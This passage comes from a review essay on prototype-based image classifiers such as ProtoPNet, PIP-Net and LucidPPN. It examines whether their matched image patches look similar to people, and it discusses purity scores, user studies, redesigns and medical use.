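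The choice of alterations determines which differences the network learns to ignore. If they include a change of hue, a green patch and its bluish copy must get the same prototype, so the network learns to ignore hue. Random JPEG compression made ProtoPNet less sensitive to artefacts for a similar reason. Nauta and colleagues brought human perception into the training by choosing alterations after which people would still consider the two views similar.

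They took the alterations from *TrivialAugment* (2021), which applies one alteration at a time rather than several. *LucidPPN* uses the same variant as PIP-Net and calls it by a name that indicates it leaves out colour changes. When LucidPPN's researchers randomly rotated the hues of bird photographs, PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0%. For birds, this dependence on hue may bring the network closer to people, since people notice when a yellow bird turns purple.

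The alignment loss addresses only half of Hoffmann and colleagues' two-way condition. It trains the network to treat two similar-looking views alike, but it never compares patches from different photographs, so patches that look different can still share a prototype. Because both views come from the same photograph, they also share its watermark, its camera traces and any sticker beside a skin lesion. Unless an alteration disturbs these clues, the loss does not discourage the network from relying on them, which may be why PIP-Net learned the sticker prototypes in skin photographs.

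Nauta and colleagues evaluated the prototypes by their purity, the share of a prototype's ten best-matching patches that contain the same labelled part of the bird. The table shows the results on test images.

| Network | Backbone | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | ResNet | 0.14 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet | 0.36 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet | 0.46 |
| PIP-Net before adding labels | ResNet | 0.29 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet | 0.65 |
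| PIP-Net before adding labels | ConvNeXt | 0.60 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt | 0.93 |

More than half of the improvement from 0.46 to 0.93 appears only with the newer ConvNeXt backbone. With a ResNet, alignment without labels does worse than ProtoPNet, but adding labels more than doubles its purity. Labels therefore can't be the whole problem, and they seem to work best combined with alignment. PIP-Net also divides the image into a finer grid, which may account for some of the gain.

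Purity measures agreement with part labels, not with people's judgements of likeness. Nauta and colleagues point out that a prototype for "anything bright blue" can have low purity even though its meaning is obvious. A misleading prototype like the webbed foot could also have perfect purity. Nauta and colleagues say PIP-Net's prototypes correlate better with human vision, but purity scores don't directly measure this.

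### LucidPPN's separate colour branch

A person looking at ten PIP-Net patches still has to guess whether colour or something else produced the match. LucidPPN reduces this guesswork by processing colour separately.

One branch receives a greyscale image, in which the brightness of each pixel is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. A ConvNeXt backbone turns this image into a 28 by 28 map for each prototype. The other branch receives the colour image shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, so each pixel summarises the colour of a small area. This branch processes each pixel separately and therefore can't detect outlines or texture. The values in both branches' maps lie between 0 and 1.

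LucidPPN multiplies the two maps position by position and keeps the highest product for each prototype. Suppose a prototype represents the yellow head of some species, and the test photograph shows a bird with a grey head and a yellow belly.

| Position in the photograph | Shape and texture | Colour | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Throat | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Belly | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

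The throat is the best match, with 0.6 for shape and texture and 0.7 for colour, which gives a product of 0.42. Both values have to come from the same position. The two maps' highest values are both 0.9, but they occur at different positions, so their product of 0.81 doesn't count. Each species has one prototype per body part, and its total is the average of their best products. If the other three prototypes of this species reach 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the total is 0.63.

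Because the colour and texture values are multiplied, a strong match in texture can't make up for the wrong colour the way it apparently did for the green catbird prototype. With a colour value of 0.2, the product can't exceed 0.2. If colour doesn't matter for a prototype, the colour branch can learn to give many colours a high value. The bar of colours in the explanation, taken from the best-matching patches, would then show a wide range.

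LucidPPN's training loss has three terms. The first ties each prototype's greyscale map to a body part, using outlines from PDiscoNet, a separate network that finds parts without part labels. The second trains the greyscale branch to recognise the species on its own, so that it uses shape and texture as much as it can. The third trains the combined prediction. *OPAL* (2026), which presents a prototype network with a single training stage, criticises LucidPPN's dependence on PDiscoNet. If PDiscoNet confuses two parts, LucidPPN's prototypes will probably confuse them too.

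The table shows accuracy on the four datasets. The last two rows come from a separate comparison, so LucidPPN's figures differ slightly between rows.

| | Birds (CUB) | Cars | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 84.3% | 88.2% | 80.8% | 91.8% |
| LucidPPN | 81.5% | 91.6% | 79.4% | 95.0% |
| LucidPPN, greyscale branch only | 80.4% | 91.7% | 78.6% | 93.6% |
| LucidPPN, both branches | 81.8% | 91.7% | 78.9% | 95.3% |

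Colour doesn't improve accuracy on cars, which makes sense because the same model comes in many colours. More surprisingly, it adds only 1.4 points on birds. When the researchers randomly rotated the hues, the full network's accuracy on birds fell from 81.9% to 71.7%. The greyscale branch stayed at 80.3%, but only because they kept each pixel's brightness constant. The full network had relied on colour for many decisions that it could have made without it. This supports the view that training rewards any feature that helps to predict the label, whether or not that feature is necessary.

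In a user study, 30 people saw LucidPPN's explanations and another 30 saw PIP-Net's. For each of ten bird photographs, participants looked at the evidence for the network's two most probable species, without scores, and guessed which one it had predicted. They were right 67.9% of the time with LucidPPN and 60.0% with PIP-Net, compared with 50% for random guessing (one-sided p = 0.044). A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −1 to 17 percentage points, so the advantage could be large or absent.

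Even if the advantage is real, separating colour may not be the reason for it. LucidPPN's explanations always showed four parts, with a drawing of a bird showing where each belongs, while PIP-Net's showed between one and four parts. Both networks had classified all the photographs correctly, so participants could also succeed by recognising the species. The study measures simulatability, and nobody judged whether the matched patches looked alike.

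The main objection, which *LucidPPN* acknowledges, is that one number still combines shape and texture. For the catbird prototype, the two branches could have shown that green mattered little, but not whether dots, contrast or outline caused the match. JPEG artefacts also survive the conversion to greyscale, and their effect would be hidden in the shape-and-texture value.

Colour is also only partly separated. Under the greyscale formula, pure yellow has a brightness of 0.89 and pure blue 0.11, so the greyscale branch can still distinguish a yellow belly from a blue one. The colour branch also receives brightness, because a pixel's colour includes how light it is. Replacing a black wing with a white one could therefore change both values.

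### Training on human judgements of similarity

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, trained a network on people's judgments of which images look alike. Each person saw a reference image and picked the more similar of two others. The network compares whole images and has no prototypes, but it supports its decisions much as a prototype network does, by showing the nearest training images.

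Its objective gives equal weight to cross-entropy and to the penalty

max(d(r, a) − d(r, b) + 1, 0),

where d is the distance between vectors, r is the reference, a is the image the person chose and b is the one they rejected. If a is at distance 2 and b at 2.4, the penalty is 0.6. It disappears once b is at least 1 further away than a.

Liu and colleagues first tried this on drawings of imaginary insects with a simulated viewer. Head and body size determined the species, while tail length and texture were irrelevant. The viewer gave each property a fixed weight when judging similarity, like the viewer in the two-feature example. About 90% of the time, it preferred the matches of a network trained on its judgements to those of a network trained only on labels. When the researchers derived the comparisons from the labels instead, the preference fell to 51%, so the gain came from the similarity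 judgements and not from extra information about the species.

Matching patches more as people do did not always help the viewer identify the species. A viewer who considered only tail length and texture preferred the new matches 92% of the time, but identified the species about as accurately with them (75.9%) as with the old ones (75.3%).

Participants saw a test image next to the nearest training image from each class and chose a class without seeing the network's prediction. In a separate task, each network retrieved one image from the same class, and participants picked the one closer to the test image.

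| | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, network trained on labels | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Correct choices, network also trained on human judgements | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Correct choices, random image from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Preference for the second network's match | 53.2% | 51.6% |

Decisions improved greatly, but the matches hardly looked more similar, and the preference for X-rays was not statistically significant. If the images from the correct class were about equally convincing, most of the improvement probably came from a less confusing image of the wrong class. In the insect experiments, removing human judgements that favoured an image of the wrong class improved decisions but slightly reduced likeness, so better decisions don't prove that the similarity gap shrank. The butterfly test is also small, with about 40 images of four species.

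Liu and colleagues warn against training a separate network purely on human judgements to choose the examples while another network decides the label. This would be an easier way to produce convincing matches, but the examples would have no connection to the decision. They call this "persuasion rather than justification". To bring the matches behind a decision closer to human judgements, a redesign has to change the vectors that produce the label.

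Muttenthaler and colleagues have since trained larger models on human judgements, using a method called AligNet. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking*, the models developed a hierarchy of concepts without being explicitly trained on one. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) applies the idea to short clips of people. Participants had to "focus on what the people are doing" when they chose the odd one out, so a model trained on their answers learns similarity of actions rather than of colours or backgrounds.

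*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) presents a similarity measure that lets the user name in words which aspect of the images to compare. In one video, the overall similarity between frames depends mainly on the camera angle and the sunlight, but the measure can track the position of a cup's handle instead. A measure like this could compare two bird patches separately by colour and by texture. The study scores a model by the share of people who agree with its choice, so a model can exceed the level of human agreement just by picking the most popular answer. If people's votes split 60%, 30% and 10%, a model that picks the favourite scores 60%, while two randomly chosen people agree only 46% of the time.

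These methods were built for whole images or video, and the available judgements are of the same kind. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares 162 models using a collection of nearly 4.6 million odd-one-out choices, but these concern 1,854 kinds of object rather than patches. To train a ProtoPNet this way, a developer would need judgements about patches, such as which of two brown heads looks more like a third. Better general-purpose backbones may not solve the problem either. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found no correlation between performance and interpretability to people across six vision models, though that is a small sample.

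The closest attempt with prototypes is a framework called R3, which Elhadri and colleagues describe in their survey. R3 trains a model on people's preferences among prototypes, then uses that model to reweight, replace and retrain the prototypes. Elhadri and colleagues warn that such feedback can lower accuracy when the features that separate the classes don't match human intuition. An example would be two sparrow species that differ only in a detail most people overlook.

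### Layers built on Tversky's model

Training on human judgements changes the vectors, but they are usually still compared by an ordinary distance or angle. Doumbouya and colleagues instead changed the similarity formula to follow Tversky's contrast model. That model compares sets of features, but training a neural network requires quantities that vary smoothly, so they used a learned vector to represent each feature. An image has a feature if the dot product of the image's vector and the feature's vector is positive, and the size of the dot product measures how strongly the feature is present.

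Suppose patch a has the values 2, 1 and −1 for three features, and patch b has 3, −1 and 2. They share only the first feature. In the image experiments, the network multiplies the two values of a shared feature, which gives 6 here. The feature found only in a counts for 1, and the one found only in b counts for 2. If the weights are 1 for shared features, 0.8 for features found only in the first patch being compared and 0.2 for features found only in the second, the similarity of a to b is 6 − 0.8 − 0.4 = 4.8. The similarity of b to a is 6 − 1.6 − 0.2 = 4.2. A real network learns these weights during training.

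Doumbouya and colleagues replaced the last layer of a ResNet-50 with this calculation and tested it on NABirds, another collection of bird photographs. When they kept the backbone fixed, accuracy rose from 36.0% to 44.9%. When they trained the whole network, the two versions performed almost equally (83.6% against 83.7%), probably because the backbone could adapt to either formula.

These results show that the formula is useful for classification, but they don't show that its similarities match human ones. For evidence of that match, the researchers rely on earlier psychological studies of Tversky's model, which don't guarantee that a network will learn the features people notice. For example, a Tversky layer could treat a compression artefact as a prominent shared feature. Its prototypes are also learned vectors for whole classes, so a developer would still have to apply the formula to image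 patches.

### Splitting prototypes and isolating parts

*Personalized Interpretability* starts from a trained PIP-Net and splits the prototypes that mix two concepts, such as a head and a wing. The method copies each such prototype, then trains the original on the patches that the user assigned to one concept and the copy on the rest. Participants considered 71 to 92% of the selected prototypes inconsistent, depending on the dataset, and rated 80 to 88% of the split ones as more consistent than before. On birds, average purity rose from 0.84 to 0.90 without a loss of accuracy. On computer-generated birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits increased.

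PIP-Net had such prototypes to split, which confirms that aligning two views of one patch doesn't keep different-looking patches apart. The ratings are less conclusive about whether splitting the prototypes helped, because participants rated the result of their own sorting and no group rated a random split for comparison. People also disagreed about where to divide the prototypes. Two users agreed on 89% of the assignments for birds but only 50% for cats and dogs, so a split that suits one person may confuse another.

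A match can also look wrong because the score depends on something outside the patch. In a transformer, the vector at the bird's head may partly describe its wings or the branch it sits on. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured this by replacing a matched region with a uniform colour. A ProtoPNet with a transformer backbone still assigned the blank region 84% of the original evidence.

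In another test, the ProtoPNet's accuracy on CUB fell from 82.9% to 42.6% when the network processed each matched region alone. Some of that loss occurred because the network had never processed isolated regions, but retraining its last layers on them restored accuracy only to 54.3%.

Tomczyk and colleagues then built IsoPartFormer, which divides the bird into six parts and encodes each one without access to the others. It compares each part with a prototype of the same part for every species. It also compares pairs of parts, and the explanation lists those comparisons separately. The network scored 91.9% on CUB, 0.7 points less than the same design without this isolation. When the researchers blanked out a part, that part kept only 6% of its evidence.

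Isolation thus removes one cause of the similarity gap with little loss of accuracy, because the network now compares only what is inside the region it displays. It can still respond to a property of that region that people don't expect, such as the red color of a webbed foot, which isolation doesn't change.

In a pilot study, 33 people used explanations from IsoPartFormer and three other methods. When choosing among four species, they were right 43.4% of the time with IsoPartFormer and 39.4% with ProtoViT, an earlier transformer with prototypes. They correctly predicted the network's decision 51.5% of the time with IsoPartFormer and 46.5% with ProtoViT. These percentages all fit 99 answers per method, which would make the differences four and five answers. The only significant difference the researchers report is with PDiscoFormer, the weakest of the four methods.

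### Which redesigns people have judged

The studies with people asked quite different questions, and several of them had nothing to do with whether a match looks right.

| Redesign | Question for participants | Direct test of likeness? |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | None in the purity test | No |
| LucidPPN | Which species did the network choose? | No |
| Training on human judgements (Liu and colleagues) | Which retrieved image is closer to the test image? | Yes, for whole images |
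| Tversky layers | None in the image classification tests | No |
| Interactive splitting | Are the patches of each new prototype more consistent? | Partly, among a prototype's own patches |
| IsoPartFormer | Which species is it, and which did the network choose? | No |

The one direct test found a preference of 53% for butterflies and moths, barely above chance. The best available test of matched patches, by Davoodi and colleagues, covered neither PIP-Net nor LucidPPN, so nobody knows whether people would accept more matches from these two networks than from ProtoPNet.

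## Whether prototype reasoning is still transparent

Chen and colleagues presented ProtoPNet as a network with "a transparent reasoning process". That phrase can mean at least three things:

- A person can check by hand how the similarity scores add up to a label.
- Each prototype corresponds to a real patch of a training image.
- A person who sees a matched pair knows why the network matched it.

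The similarity gap mainly casts doubt on the claim about the reason, which is probably what most users want from an explanation. It hardly affects the claims about the sum and the patch.

### What ProtoPNet's designers claimed

Chen and colleagues accurately compare their network to a "scoring sheet" for each species, but the sheet can be very long. They reached their best accuracy on cropped bird photographs, 84.8%, by adding up the totals of three networks with 2,000 prototypes each, or 6,000 scores in all. Willard and colleagues later showed that the sheet can be shorter, with a network that reached 86.2% on uncropped photographs using only 253 prototypes. But a user who sees only the strongest matches can't check the sum, and Soria and colleagues showed that two images can have the same explanation of this kind and still get different labels.

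Even a complete and correct sum doesn't show that the network needed the evidence it used. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* describes a method that keeps the backbone and prototypes fixed and finds many sets of final weights that are about equally accurate. In one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another, fairly different one. A user could verify the arithmetic in both versions and still have two different explanations for the same label.

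The claim about patches depends on projection, which, as Chen and colleagues put it, lets a person "conceptually equate each prototype with a training image patch". The claim holds for any network that uses projection, although the displayed rectangle may not cover the pixels that mattered. But a prototype can be a real patch and still look nothing like the images it helps to classify. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) shows that a prototype network can classify birds with 85% accuracy using patches of cars as its prototypes. This is close to the best figure that *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* reports for the same design, 85.8%, so high accuracy is not evidence that the matches make sense.

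Chen and colleagues write that ProtoPNet looks at a region "because this region is similar to that prototypical example". Cynthia Rudin, who helped design ProtoPNet, uses it in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) to support her argument that developers should build models that provide their own explanations, instead of attaching explanations to models that nobody understands. She calls ProtoPNet's explanations "the actual computations of the model".

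That is true of the vectors, scores and weights, but not of the two crops that a person sees. For example, in describing a clay-coloured sparrow, Rudin writes that one prototype "seems to be comparing the bird's head" and another "seems to consider the abdomen and leg". "Seems" is accurate because she has to infer the feature from the pictures, like any other viewer.

Rudin also objects to heatmaps, and her objection applies in part to prototypes. A heatmap shows which part of an image a network uses, but not how it uses that part. In her example, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on one photograph of a dog. A matched pair is more informative than a heatmap because it includes a training example and usually differs from one species to another. But it still doesn't show whether the network used the colour, texture or shape of the region.

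By Rudin's definition, a function too complicated for anyone to understand is a black box. ProtoPNet's backbone fits this definition, but the calculation that follows it doesn't. Rudin describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to models with only light constraints, and ProtoPNet belongs in between.

### The argument for the two-way condition

Hoffmann and colleagues hold that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if it finds two patches similar exactly when a person does. Their argument for this condition has roughly six steps:

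1. An interpretable system describes its decisions simply, in terms that mean something to the user, and the description matches what the system did.
2. ProtoPNet describes a decision by showing pairs of patches with high similarity scores.
3. When one person explains a judgement to another by pointing to two similar things, the explanation works only if both find them similar for the same reasons.
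4. If the network's score and the user's judgement depend on different features, the user has to make sense of the vectors behind the score.
5. Those vectors come from a backbone that people can't interpret.
6. So the pairs explain a decision only if the network and the user find the same patches similar.

Step 3 requires the network and its users to have the same reasons, but the conclusion mentions only the same verdicts. The two-way condition is therefore necessary for shared reasons but not sufficient, since a network could reach its users' verdicts for different reasons.

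Step 4 overlooks the possibility of learning someone's reasons without sharing them. A beginner who would sort bird photographs by colour may still work out that a birdwatcher sorts them by wing bars, by watching what changes her answer. Researchers can study a prototype in the same way, by editing the image and measuring how much each property matters. The argument therefore shows that matched pairs alone are not enough to understand a prototype network, but it doesn't rule out understanding one. Hoffmann and colleagues are almost as careful when they write that displaying similarities "does not per-se yield interpretability".

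### Whether the condition is too strong

Taken literally, the condition covers every possible pair of patches, so a single exception violates it. People wouldn't meet this standard with each other. They often disagree about which of three similar images is the odd one out, yet they can still explain their judgements to one another. The condition also covers patches with deliberately crafted noise, which hardly anyone will come across by accident.

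A more reasonable condition would be that the network and its users agree about most patches in the kind of images the network will classify. This is enough for some purposes. Someone sorting holiday photographs of birds needs to know which labels to trust. If matches that look right to them usually come with correct labels, it may not matter what the similarity scores depend on.

However, ordinary images often fail to reveal that a network and a person are matching patches for different reasons, because visual properties tend to occur together. Take the prototype that shows a webbed foot but responds mainly to red. Suppose a collection contains 100 patches of feet, of which 90 are red and webbed, 5 are red but not webbed, and 5 are webbed but grey. A network that accepts every red foot and a person who accepts every webbed foot will agree on 90 of the 100. If instead 20 feet are red and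 webbed, 40 are only red and 40 are only webbed, the same network and person will agree on 20. The agreement rate therefore reflects the collection as much as the network. Hoffmann and colleagues' half-compressed photographs hid the networks' reliance on compression in the same way.

Agreement on ordinary images is therefore enough for a user who stays with similar images and only wants to know when to trust a label. But predicting what the network will do with photographs from a new source, or learning from it which features distinguish two classes, requires knowing the actual reason for a match.

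### Replies to the criticism

Hoffmann and colleagues describe their paper as a call for caution. They write that ProtoPNets usually produce decisions people can understand, and they accept the "general usefulness" of prototype explanations.

ProtoPNet's designers don't appear to have published a point-by-point reply, but several of their later papers address parts of the problem. Ma and colleagues, who include Chen and Rudin, concede that a single matched pair is ambiguous, and that this contributes to the gap between the network's explanations and human judgements of similarity. They therefore show several patches for each prototype. They consider importance scores helpful but incomplete, since the scores leave open questions such as "Texture is important in this prototype, but what kind of texture in particular?"

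Willard and colleagues, another group that includes Rudin, treat prototype quality as something developers can optimise. Their prototype score is the average of Huang and colleagues' consistency and stability scores and a new measure of how few prototypes the network uses. With a ResNet-50 backbone, tuning the training for both accuracy and this score raised the score from 67.6 to 81.4 out of 100, while accuracy fell only from 86.4% to 86.2%. But none of the three measures compares a similarity score with what people see, and the researchers acknowledge that their measures leave out other desirable qualities.

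*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, whose authors also include Chen and Rudin, most directly acknowledges that the problem is still open. It cites Hoffmann and colleagues' paper among the "standing concerns around the interpretability of ProtoPNets" and notes that its method would work with any future design that addresses them. It defends prototypes on the more practical ground that users can easily find faults in a trained ProtoPNet and, with the new method, fix them within seconds.

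Another reply is that developers can add explanations of the similarity score. This is a good answer to the six-step argument, but if users need an importance score to understand a match, the transparency comes from an experiment with the network rather than from the resemblance between two pictures. Rudin criticises explanations that come from a second model because that model may use different features from the first. Importance scores avoid this problem because they are measured on the network itself, but they are still summaries and can miss any property that was not edited.

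Developers can also redesign the network so that its matches agree better with people's. This would answer the criticism more fully than adding an explanation, but so far there is little direct evidence that any redesign has achieved it.

### When a match looks right

The most practical defence of prototypes is that users can take a bad match as a warning. If the network matches a bird's head with a twig, anyone can see that something is wrong, whereas an ordinary classifier would give only the label.

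*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* provides good evidence that people with no special training can find a visible fault in a prototype network and repair it with little loss of accuracy. The researchers added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species, and trained a ProtoPNet that learned to rely on the squares. They then asked 31 people, recruited online, to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. On average, participants removed 80.8 prototypes and finished in 33.6 minutes, only 2.1 of which were computation. The corrected networks were on average 0.5 percentage points less accurate.

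The task was easy because the squares were conspicuous and the instructions told participants what to look for. Even so, the number of prototypes they removed had a standard deviation of 44.6, so they differed widely in what they considered a fault.

Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that had learned to respond to the word "portable", which indicates the type of X-ray machine. She writes that with an interpretable model, the problem "would never have gone unnoticed". This is plausible for a printed word, and users of a later prototype network did notice that some of its prototypes responded to coloured stickers. It is much less plausible for JPEG compression, because users would have no reason to suspect it.

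Inspecting a network's prototypes protects users only from the faults that inspection can detect. Suppose 20 of 100 prototype networks rely on a misleading clue. If the clue is visible in 15 of those 20, a careful inspector rejects 15 networks, and 5 of the 85 that pass are faulty, or about 6%. If the clue is visible in only two, 18 of the 98 that pass are faulty, or about 18%, which is barely below the original 20%. Users may wrongly find both inspections equally reassuring. In Kim and colleagues' study, people accepted more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions even without a hidden clue.

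Although a bad match is therefore good evidence of a fault, a convincing match only weakly suggests that there is none. The more often misleading clues in the images are invisible, the weaker this evidence is.

### Medical images

Doctors and medical researchers are among the main intended users of prototype networks. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) argues that prototypes suit clinicians, who often think of typical cases when they make a judgement. For example, a model could predict a patient's risk by pointing to earlier patients with similar records, so that clinicians "can see tangible evidence supporting each risk assessment". Whether the earlier patients are evidence depends on what the model compared, since two patients can seem similar because they have the same disease or because they were scanned by the same machine.

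Hoffmann and colleagues consider the similarity gap much more serious in medicine than in bird photographs, where they think people can easily spot any flaw. Their experiment suggests that this is too optimistic about birds, because nothing in the matched pictures revealed the compression. But they are right that medical images are harder. Almost anyone can tell a bird's head from its stomach, while few people can judge whether two patches of skin or lung tissue show the same condition. They also mention researchers who hope to learn something new about a disease from the patterns a network has found. These researchers are the most vulnerable to misleading matches, because they can't reject a match as medically implausible if they don't yet know what is plausible.

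*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* describes a case study in which researchers trained a ProtoPNet to sort photographs of skin lesions into seven types. They judged that 10 of its 21 prototypes either didn't focus on the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of them raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. Their method indicated that the network needed the tenth, which seemed to respond to something irrelevant. When they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

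The network evidently depended on this prototype, but the picture didn't show why. The skin around a lesion might contain useful medical information, or the prototype might reflect a trace of the camera or clinic that was correlated with certain diagnoses. Removing the prototype would discard real evidence in the first case, while keeping it would make the network unreliable elsewhere in the second. The researchers treat the warning as an advantage of their method because it prevents an unexpected loss of accuracy. That is fair, but a drop in accuracy on photographs from the same collection can't distinguish between the two explanations, since a misleading clue would also improve accuracy there.

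The case study also can't replace a clinical evaluation. The researchers describe their changes as "non-expert refinement", and the network was not very accurate to begin with, given that ordinary moles make up about 67% of the collection. A dermatologist might have recognised what the tenth prototype showed, but medical training helps only with features that a doctor can see and knows how to interpret. It helps little with traces left by a scanner or a laboratory's stain.

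Many medical prototype networks already explain little to clinicians. In their survey, Le and colleagues describe a class of models that are interpretable mainly because they show similarity to a prototype, without linking the prototype to a concept people understand. A clinician using such a model learns that a scan is similar to a prototype but has to guess in what respect.

### Where the survey places the problem

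In their survey of 53 papers (2025, revised 2026), Elhadri and colleagues treat the similarity gap as one of two problems with prototype quality. Similarity is about whether a match between part of an image and a prototype makes sense to a person. The other problem, which they call semantics, is whether a prototype means anything to people and is relevant to the task.

They describe an unresolved gap between the similarity the network computes and the similarity people see, and they rely partly on Kim and colleagues' ratings to show that it exists. Those ratings are much stronger evidence of the gap in ProtoTree than in ProtoPNet.

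The survey's conclusion describes prototype models as "intrinsically interpretable", but an earlier section says they are "not intrinsically interpretable in practice". The two statements are compatible if the first refers to the design and the second to the result. According to the survey, people consider ProtoPNet interpretable because its last step is a simple weighted sum, its decisions depend only on the prototypes, and the prototypes represent meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two properties, but the prototypes may not be meaningful, because the network learns them without any information about what people would recognise as a concept.

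For future work, Elhadri and colleagues recommend similarity measures that agree better with human judgement, and networks that represent colour, shape and texture separately. They warn that cosine similarity is "an unreliable metric for similarity", although many newer prototype networks have adopted it for its accuracy. They also point out that editing the image explains a match faithfully, while a vision-language model's description may not.

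Progress on these questions has been slow partly because researchers have built far more prototype networks than they have examined. Of the 53 papers in the survey, 45 present methods and only three are analyses. Elhadri and colleagues note that testing explanations with experts on real tasks is widely seen as the best evaluation, but that few researchers do it because of the cost. They also found no papers in their collection that tackled the challenges of safety and practical use, including protection against misleading human feedback.
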